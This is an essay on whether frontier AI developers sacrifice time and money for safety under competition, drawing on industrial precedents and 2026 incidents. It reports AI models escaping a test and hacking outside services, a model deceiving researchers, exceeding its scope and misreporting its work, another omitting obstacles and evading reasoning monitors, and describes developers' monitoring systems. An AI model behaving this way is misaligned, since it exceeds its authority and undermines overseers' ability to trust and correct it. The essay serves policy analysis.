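| Rose, accidents at 35 airlines, 1957–86 | Lower profit margin in the previous year | More accidents at smaller airlines, no clear effect at the largest | Secure lead for smaller firms, though low accountability near bankruptcy also fits |
| Rose, incidents at 26 airlines, 1981–86 | Lower profit margin in the previous year | More reported incidents at small and medium-sized airlines, slightly fewer at large ones | The same, with doubts about reporting |
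| Madsen, reported by BYU News, 133 airlines, 1990–2007 | Distance from a profit target | Accidents most likely close to the target | None clearly |
| Cohn and Wardlaw, American workplaces | More debt or a sudden loss of income | More injuries | Secure lead, where the firm already has a reason to prevent harm |
| *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* | Lenders' power after a broken covenant | Worse workplace safety | Secure lead in part, since slack matters but the threat is not a rival |
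| Charles and colleagues, American metal mines | Higher metal prices | More injuries and broken rules | Against secure lead, since a profitable boom made mines less safe |
| Charles and colleagues, American metal mines | Extra cash without more valuable output | Fewer injuries | Secure lead |
| Rose, review of airline deregulation | Competition on fares after 1978 | Accidents kept falling along the earlier trend | Against a strong form of secure lead |
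| Rose, review of commuter airlines | Stricter FAA rules for every commuter airline | Passenger deaths fell by more than half | Binding rules, weakly, because jets improved too |
| Rose, review of responses to crashes | Loss of share value and passengers | Small, brief penalties; effect on later safety not measured | Neither for nor against accountability, but it suggests that markets alone supply little of it |

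## What frontier AI developers have paid for safety so far

Rose had thirty years of airline accidents to study, but the useful record for frontier AI developers covers most of one year, and much of it comes from the companies' own announcements. Still, in 2026 several of them gave up time, staff and a planned product for safety while competing closely with each other and without a public order from any regulator, which the secure-lead view gives little reason to expect.

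OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leaders. No reliable figure exists for either company's market share, so revenue is a rough substitute. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. For OpenAI, the Business Times reported more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. OpenAI is unlikely to have grown that much in six weeks, so the two reports may use different measures of revenue. On any of these figures, neither company was far enough ahead to ignore the other.

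### OpenAI's pauses in training

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release.

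On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released and that had played no part in the attack, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release in response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

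OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, so it lost little or none of its revenue, which at $40 billion a year is roughly $1.5 billion every two weeks. It mainly lost time on its next models, and it reduced that loss by continuing smaller training runs.

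The delay to Astra was also not entirely spontaneous. OpenAI had already promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it stopped the Astra work that failed its new security requirements and let the rest continue. This may have kept the promise, if the new requirements were the safeguards the policy called for. Breaking a published promise of this kind can embarrass a company and the executives who signed it.

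The second pause came in September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Both pauses have ended, but OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and intends to continue until it trusts its safeguards. This could make it harder to teach a model to use the web, though OpenAI has published no estimate of the effect.

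Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to look for holes in its own defences. Its test agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the research systems to the outside. These findings suggest that the pause was worthwhile and that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July were not enough.

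The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, also reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

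These pauses fit the accountability view fairly well. Each followed an incident traceable to OpenAI, and the July attack had a named victim that could complain. They fit the secure-lead view badly, since OpenAI had a close rival and still paused. A supporter of that view could answer that a delay of a few weeks is minor, and that a developer might resist one of six months. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether or not developers do so by choice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, cautioned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last.

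### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks it would carry out without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, misled researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, and OpenAI cancelled the release in late September.

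OpenAI had plenty of money but was under pressure to move quickly. It was competing closely for business customers with Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. By November, OpenAI had postponed its own share listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a missed release raised the chance of losing that value by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $1.25 billion, or nearly two weeks of revenue at the lower estimate.

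OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra and smaller related models. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 as better and cheaper than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one test of professional work, so the company seems to have stayed near the front despite the delay.

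It is less clear how much the delay improved safety. OpenAI had complained that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the replacement. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1, but we can't tell without a published comparison of the two. Thezvi argues that more capable models pose harder problems and make tests more misleading, so an unchanged score means safety has fallen behind.

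Customers may also have influenced the cancellation. A business doesn't want software that goes beyond its instructions and gives a false account of what it did. Fixing such faults counts as ordinary competition by Dafoe's definition, since buyers reward it. OpenAI might have held the model back even if it could have hurt no one but its customers. The security checks during training are a purer example of giving something up for safety, because customers never see them.

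### Anthropic and Meta

In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. On 31 August, Anthropic described its response to these incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, though OODA Loop reported that some high-risk exercises were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic gave no date for restarting the outside tests.

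The halt to outside testing is an awkward example of paying for safety, because testing is itself a safety measure. While the halt lasts, Anthropic avoids further accidents during tests but learns less about what its models can do. The halt is a cost to Anthropic if it delays a release until the tests are complete, but if it releases the model anyway, the public bears the risk.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally handle the first stage of training, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic described the effort as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". Each reassigned team had to meet security targets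 before returning to its usual work.

The transfer began in early April, months before the July disclosures and at about the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking ability. The transfer therefore came before the public could blame Anthropic for an accident, which counts against a simple version of the accountability view. But better security also protects Anthropic from theft of its models, a loss it would mostly bear itself.

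Meta, a challenger funded by a large advertising business, has said less. In September, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited safety and security concerns as the reason for delaying a Muse model, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta had also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. We do not know how much the delay cost or whether those incidents caused it.

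| Act | What the company gave up | What prompted it | What happened next | Did rivals do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, with a longer wait for the largest run | The July attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Largest run restarted on 28 August | Anthropic paused riskier training after its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September pause | 11 days of training its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access | No matching pause announced |
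| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship release planned for October | Poor conduct in internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November | Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public in April |
| Anthropic, tests and training | Outside security tests, and several weeks of riskier training | Unauthorised access during tests | Most training resumed by 31 August, no date given for outside tests | OpenAI paused training too |
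| Anthropic, staff | The work of about 150 product engineers, and new features | Security concerns from April | Teams return once they meet security targets | OpenAI also expanded its security work |
| Meta, Muse | An earlier release | Safety and security concerns, by its own account | Length of delay not stated | Similar to OpenAI's delay of Astra |

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, so neither gained as much on the other as it would have if only its rival had paused. They do not seem to have planned this. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, nearly two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own, so OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic had slowed down.

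### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' safety policies also take competition into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic does not have a significant lead over its competitors.

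Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" and others did not, the careful company would fall behind and the careless ones would set the pace of development. DuPont's inaction in the 1970s can be defended in a similar way. The argument also matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader loses the race if it takes more care than its lead allows.

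The revised policy almost turns the secure-lead view into a company rule. But its promise lapses in a close race, when the models predict the most danger, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. An unconditional promise might also have encouraged other developers to slow down, as it would in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and Anthropic gave up some of that influence in February.

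OpenAI's clause is narrower. Its Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities of that type and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

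The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released a comparable system at 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet that condition, although the requirement about overall risk might stop it sooner. But the condition does prevent the endless undercutting found in race models. Two developers that both followed it could not take turns going below each other, because each would have to stay above the other, so the danger comes from a third company with no such rule.

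OpenAI did not announce any use of this clause in its 2026 posts about Astra, and it is rewriting the Framework, so the clause may not survive. Anthropic paused some of its training that summer, even though OpenAI was close behind or level and Anthropic's February policy would probably have allowed it to continue. These clauses set out the minimum each company promises. Both have so far done somewhat more, but neither has yet faced a rival that gained a clear advantage by skipping the same precautions.

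### What safety costs in an ordinary month

Monitoring and routine tests could cost more over several years than the pauses that attract attention. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has built a similar system, which blocks suspicious actions automatically and alerts a person.

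The 20% applies only to monitored work. If a hypothetical developer spent $10 billion a year on computing and monitored $3 billion of it, the extra cost would be $600 million, or 6% of its computing budget. If its revenue were $40 billion, that would be 1.5% of sales. Measured in extra computing power, as Leike does, monitoring is a 20% tax on the work it covers. That is twice the loss he feared might be too much in a competitive market, but customers may not notice it, since an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to them directly.

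Other measurements vary widely. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reports that the additional training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train the original GPT-3. InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, though the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training material. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters meant to block dangerous requests and reported that they increased computing use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

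OpenAI has not given a comparable figure for Astra's extra refusals. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, sometimes interrupting legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. This restriction reduces sales as well as performance, because defenders who would pay for those abilities have to wait.

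Astra's training gives some reason to doubt that alignment must make a model less useful. In a simulated version of the July test, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, and OpenAI says it is a better hacker than Sol overall. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on tasks it designed after the incident, so they are weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation nobody anticipated.

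Testing time has probably shrunk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The Preparedness Framework from the same month partly attributes OpenAI's growing use of automated tests to its "faster cadence of model deployment". Automated tests can check a lot quickly, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But the change is consistent with OpenAI trying to keep C, the direct cost of safety, from growing with the number of releases. By November 2026 the pressure had eased a little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

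Developers rarely publish the share of their staff or budget that goes to safety, and the budgets they announce are weak evidence of what they spend. The best-known promise came in 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning very powerful AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share.

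| Measure | Published figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of advanced models, 2026 | About 20% more computing for monitored work | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, 2025 | 23.7% more computing, 0.38% more refusals | Anthropic |
| InstructGPT's additional training, 2022 | Under 2% of GPT-3's original training | OpenAI |
| Staff moved to security and related work, 2026 | About 150 engineers | Anthropic |
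| Time for some testers | Days in 2025, six months for GPT-4 | *Financial Times*, from people involved |
| Computing for alignment research, 2023 | 20% promised | OpenAI; sources told Fortune that it did not deliver |

The companies could afford much more than this. Assuming each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, the transfer would cost $150 million, or about 0.2% of its reported annualised revenue. The features they might have built could easily be worth more. For a developer with a close rival, the wages matter far less than the risk of falling behind.

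### Calls for rules that bind everyone

If safety measures hurt a leader mainly by making it fall behind, it should want a rule that slows its rivals too. In September 2026 both leaders asked for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, but left the slowdown to an agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

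Three days before the essay appeared, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Both companies have also backed AI bills in California, although OpenAI opposed an earlier one, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. DuPont similarly fought regulation before asking for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial motive to support safety rules, because they have already paid for monitoring, isolated research systems and security staff. A rule requiring all of this would cost them little extra, but a smaller developer would have to build it from scratch. eWeek argues that the 20% monitoring cost will make it harder for new companies to enter the market. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier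 reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was already drawing up guidelines for such documents, so it would have a head start if governments adopted the idea.

A coordinated slowdown could also save the leaders money, because each now spends heavily on new models largely to keep up with the other. They would keep their current positions while spending less. That is probably one reason Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Competitors that privately agree to slow down may break competition law, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

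The case for sincere concern rests mostly on what the companies did before anyone forced them to act. Anthropic moved its engineers in April. OpenAI cancelled a release after internal tests, although there had been no public accident involving that model. Both have also published facts that make them look bad. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe, and wrote that it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing partly because such misalignment was difficult to prevent. A company interested only in handicapping rivals would have less reason to disclose that its own tests had failed. But some of the incidents had outside victims who already knew about them, so the companies could not have kept every incident secret.

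AI developers also have a less clear interest in regulation than DuPont had. The CFC treaty created a market for DuPont's substitutes, but slower AI development would give the developers no comparable new product to sell. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable models could even hurt the leaders, since companies behind them could keep improving until they reached the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain most from a rule that also covered the companies behind them, or one that required precautions they had already paid for.

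In August, Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Someone could say this out of fear of an accident at a careless competitor or out of a wish to raise that competitor's costs. A rule that binds other companies would best serve either motive.

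Meta's opposition fits the commercial explanation, because a slowdown that keeps the leaders ahead hurts a challenger more. Meta would find a rule based on OpenAI's monitoring much harder to satisfy, because it has let anyone download many of its models, and a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computers. Zuckerberg may also think the danger is smaller. He pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse without an industry-wide agreement, which is a fair point as long as every developer that needs to wait is willing to.

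DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes when the threat of regulation faded, which suggests a way to judge between these explanations. If OpenAI and Anthropic cut their monitoring once binding rules looked unlikely, that would be good evidence that they had adopted safety measures mainly to prepare for those rules. In November, OpenAI was still training without internet access and accepting slower releases, but it had been doing so for less than two months.

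## Which conditions of the industrial cases hold for AI

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so we cannot infer from them what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if safety required a year-long pause. People often use other industries to predict this. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses the 737 MAX to argue that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but that an approaching launch date tempts them to take shortcuts. A shortcut meant for one occasion can become a habit and then part of a company's culture. The essay concludes that AI companies need binding commitments and someone to enforce them.

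The point about habits fits Boeing reasonably well. The point about rules fits less well, because Boeing built the MAX in one of the most heavily regulated industries there is. The essay contrasts aviation, where safety is a matter of law, with AI, where in 2024 it mostly was not. But if Boeing could hide the importance of MCAS from the FAA, a law on AI safety might not achieve much without a regulator able to find such things out. (The essay also reports that Boeing had pleaded guilty to fraud. The company had only agreed to do so, and a judge later rejected the deal.)

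Grey and Segerie use a wider set of precedents, including the Pinto, cigarettes and the painkiller OxyContin. In each, they find that the company started with good intentions, learned of the harm and decided to carry on. Their account of the Pinto repeats the popular misreading of Ford's memo. Tobacco is a better example for them, because the companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own research linked smoking to cancer.

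They are more doubtful about copying the Montreal Protocol. They say it worked because scientists agreed on the danger, industry had alternatives in sight, and the treaty gave developing countries money and technology. AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organisation and has more immediate effects on competition, so they think it may need new institutions. A precedent can evidently apply to AI in some respects but not others, so it makes sense to compare the conditions one at a time.

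### How long an AI lead lasts

DuPont was still the largest American producer of CFCs about 30 years after the patents expired, and GM sold about half of all American cars in both 1956 and 1965. Leads in AI are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the top position by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

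The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI's o3, o3-pro and GPT-5 later led for another 174. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, so after GPT-4's first year a company kept the lead for just under three months at a time on average. Some of the changes rest on differences that are not statistically significant, and Epoch says ignoring those would moderately lengthen several leads.

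Which developer leads also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software. By October 2026, Astra shared the top of the index with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's best model was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November. Customers do not always follow the rankings. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but still mostly uses the older Opus 5.5.

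Leading AI developers have a longer lead over open-weight and Chinese developers than over their nearest American rivals. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. It thinks both figures may understate the gap, partly because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A leader could therefore wait two or three months without falling behind these developers, but its nearest American rival might well pass it in that time.

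### What the leader gains and what harm costs it

The value of the leader's position, V, is much larger in AI than in any of the industrial cases. By 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX, and Moody's estimated that these would bring $43 billion to $54 billion in profit. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation more than 20 times that amount. Grey and Segerie expect the first company to gain market share, the best staff and data, and the power to set industry standards, all of which raise V. But companies that lost the top position in 2025 and 2026 stayed rich and often regained it, which suggests that a developer loses only a small part of V in any one round. The race becomes much more dangerous if developers come to believe that the next round is the last.

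Some AI harms can be traced much more quickly than others. OpenAI had to answer for the break-in at Hugging Face because the victim could identify the intrusion and complain, much as pharmacists and police could point to a bottle of Tylenol. Other harms are harder to trace, as the damage from CFCs was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a criminal did this, the victims might never learn which model he had used. Grey and Segerie point out that when many companies' systems together cause gradual harm, responsibility is spread across all of them.

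Boeing bore a surprisingly large share of the harm it caused. If we value each of the 346 lives lost at an invented $10 million, the deaths come to about $3.5 billion, while Boeing put its own costs at nearly $19 billion. This comparison leaves out large losses to airlines and bereaved families. An AI developer might similarly bear much of the cost of an accident that embarrassed it and drove customers away. But its share shrinks once the damage exceeds the company's value, and Grey and Segerie describe AI liability law as underdeveloped.

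DuPont also had a safer product that it could sell at a higher price once a treaty restricted the old one. A partial equivalent in AI is a dangerous ability that a company sells only to customers it has vetted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers. A rule that made every developer vet the buyers of such models would leave OpenAI with a product to sell and hurt competitors that offer downloadable models. But this works only when the danger comes from the customer. No developer can yet show that it has a model that won't pursue aims of its own, so none stands to profit from a rule that requires one.

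### Whether a rule can bind every rival

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. No AI rule does this, though the European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion.

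The American state laws carry much smaller penalties. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in every 13 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

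Both state laws let developers write their own plans. A leader that promised six months of testing and did four could break the law, while a rival that promised two weeks and did them would comply. The laws therefore do little to lower λ, the chance that a firm loses its lead by spending on safety, and they might even discourage ambitious promises. A common minimum, such as the crash standards that every car sold in America had to meet after 1966, would protect a careful leader much better.

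Thresholds based on computing power may also miss the foreign rivals that a leader worries about. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, took about 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below the threshold. So a law can cover the right companies today and still miss a capable model that someone trained with less computing power.

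The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on the debate over whether Congress should override state laws. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, applies only above 10^26 calculations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a later version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

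A market leader's incentives depend on whether national rules set a ceiling or a floor for state laws. A ceiling would hold every American developer to the same requirements, but those might be weak. A floor would let California require more of every developer that does business there. President Trump has tried to limit state laws without Congress, through an executive order that created a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC says he has no such authority.

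The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still act faster than Congress. At the debate Keith attended, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause that would restrict states for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If each leading model kept its position for the median of seven weeks, about 22 models would take the lead over those three years.

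The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the leaders: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed. A signatory that expects the others to comply has slightly less reason to hurry, but it has no remedy if one of them breaks the accord.

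A stricter American law could still bind the developers who use most of the world's AI computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Congress would need an agreement with China to bind the remaining developers.

### Learning from a first accident

Boeing, Ford and Johnson & Johnson could all change their products after people died, although Boeing was too slow to prevent a second crash less than five months after the first. The AI incidents of 2026 also left time for repairs. But Grey and Segerie note that nobody could learn from a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, so the lessons would have to come from smaller accidents, which may not give warning of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities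 could go unnoticed before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The ozone layer survived the more than ten years that CFC producers waited for better proof.

| Condition | Boeing's 737 MAX | DuPont and CFCs | GM and Ford | Tylenol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
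| How long a lead lasts | Years, shared with Airbus | Decades | At least a decade for GM | Regained within about a year | About seven weeks for a model, sometimes six months for a company |
| What the winner gains | Tens of billions of dollars | A low-profit business, 2% of revenue | Half of a large market | 15% to 20% of company profit | Valuations above $1 trillion, and perhaps lasting dominance |
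| Is harm quickly traced to its maker? | Yes | No | Rarely, while drivers took the blame | Yes, within days | Yes for a known break-in, often no for misuse or gradual harm |
| Share of harm the firm bears | Large | Almost none | Small until the late 1960s | Large, through lost sales | Large for small accidents, tiny for the worst |
| Profitable safe substitute | A safer MCAS was possible but earned nothing extra | Yes, once a treaty restricted CFCs | Safety options sold fairly well | Sealed packages | Partly, for abilities a firm can restrict |
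| Can a rule bind all rivals? | Yes, through certification | Yes, through trade limits | Yes, imports included | Yes, through packaging rules | Not yet, especially abroad |
| Room to learn after an accident | Yes, but a second crash came first | Yes, over decades | Yes | Yes | Yes so far, no for the worst case |

### The developer's own exposure

One reason for optimism is that an AI catastrophe would also hit the people who caused it. If a Boeing plane crashed, the company's directors could expect to survive and to keep their houses and perhaps their jobs. The head of an AI company could not expect that after an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over powerful AI systems. Armstrong and colleagues assume this in their race model. On this argument, a developer has more reason to pay for safety than Boeing had.

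The same reduction in risk is worth more, in absolute terms, to a company with more to lose. Suppose a catastrophe would cost an AI developer and its staff everything they have, which they value at $1 trillion. Lowering the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion to them. The same reduction in the chance of a $19 billion loss would have been worth $19 million to Boeing.

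But if the catastrophe did $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's output, the developer would bear only 1% of it. The precaution would be worth $100 billion to everyone together but only $1 billion to the developer, so a developer that weighed only its own loss would refuse to pay $5 billion for it. Safety in AI may also cost far more than connecting MCAS to a second sensor.

The argument also assumes that the developer knows the risk. Boeing misjudged it despite having every reason to avoid losing $19 billion. When there are several developers, the most optimistic one can launch a model that exposes them all equally to a disaster. Suppose five developers honestly estimate the chance that a new kind of model causes a disaster at 1%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%, and each will accept a risk of up to 2%. Four hold back, but the one with the 1% estimate launches, even though the average estimate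 is 5%.

A developer's own exposure to a catastrophe also gives it little reason to wait if rivals carry on, since, as Dziuda explained, a firm that drops out of the race would still suffer from the catastrophe. If a developer expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous model next month, waiting does not protect it, and Δp in the inequality falls to zero. Exposure is a much stronger reason for caution when rivals have to wait too.

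### A lead of weeks and a lead of a year

The inequality shows how much the length of a lead and a binding rule could matter together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI leader with a position worth $500 billion is considering three months of extra testing, which would cost $3 billion including lost income. The testing would lower the chance of a $1 trillion accident by two percentage points, and the developer would bear a quarter of the harm from such an accident. The expected benefit to the developer is 0.02 × 0.25 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, and customers pay nothing extra.

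If the leader is seven weeks ahead and its rivals are free to skip the tests, three months of testing gives one of them enough time to pass it. If this raises the leader's chance of losing its whole position by four percentage points, the expected loss is $20 billion. If the leader is a year ahead and a rule makes its rivals run the same tests, the increase might be 0.2 points, for an expected loss of $1 billion.

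| Invented case | λ | h | Cost to the developer | Benefit to the developer | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of seven weeks, rivals may skip the tests | 4% | 0.25 | $23bn | $5bn | No |
| Lead of a year, rule binds the rivals | 0.2% | 0.25 | $4bn | $5bn | Yes |
| Lead of seven weeks, rivals may skip, developer bears the most it can | 4% | 0.5 | $23bn | $10bn | No |
| Lead of a year, rule binds the rivals, little harm comes back | 0.2% | 0.1 | $4bn | $2bn | No |

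The first two rows differ only in λ, which changes whether the developer pays for safety. It pays when λ is below 0.4%. Stricter liability would not make it pay in the close race, because a developer worth $500 billion can bear at most half of the harm from a $1 trillion accident, and even then the safety measure is worth only $10 billion to it. Liability still matters once the race has eased, as the last row shows. With λ at 0.2%, the developer pays only if it bears more than a fifth of the harm.

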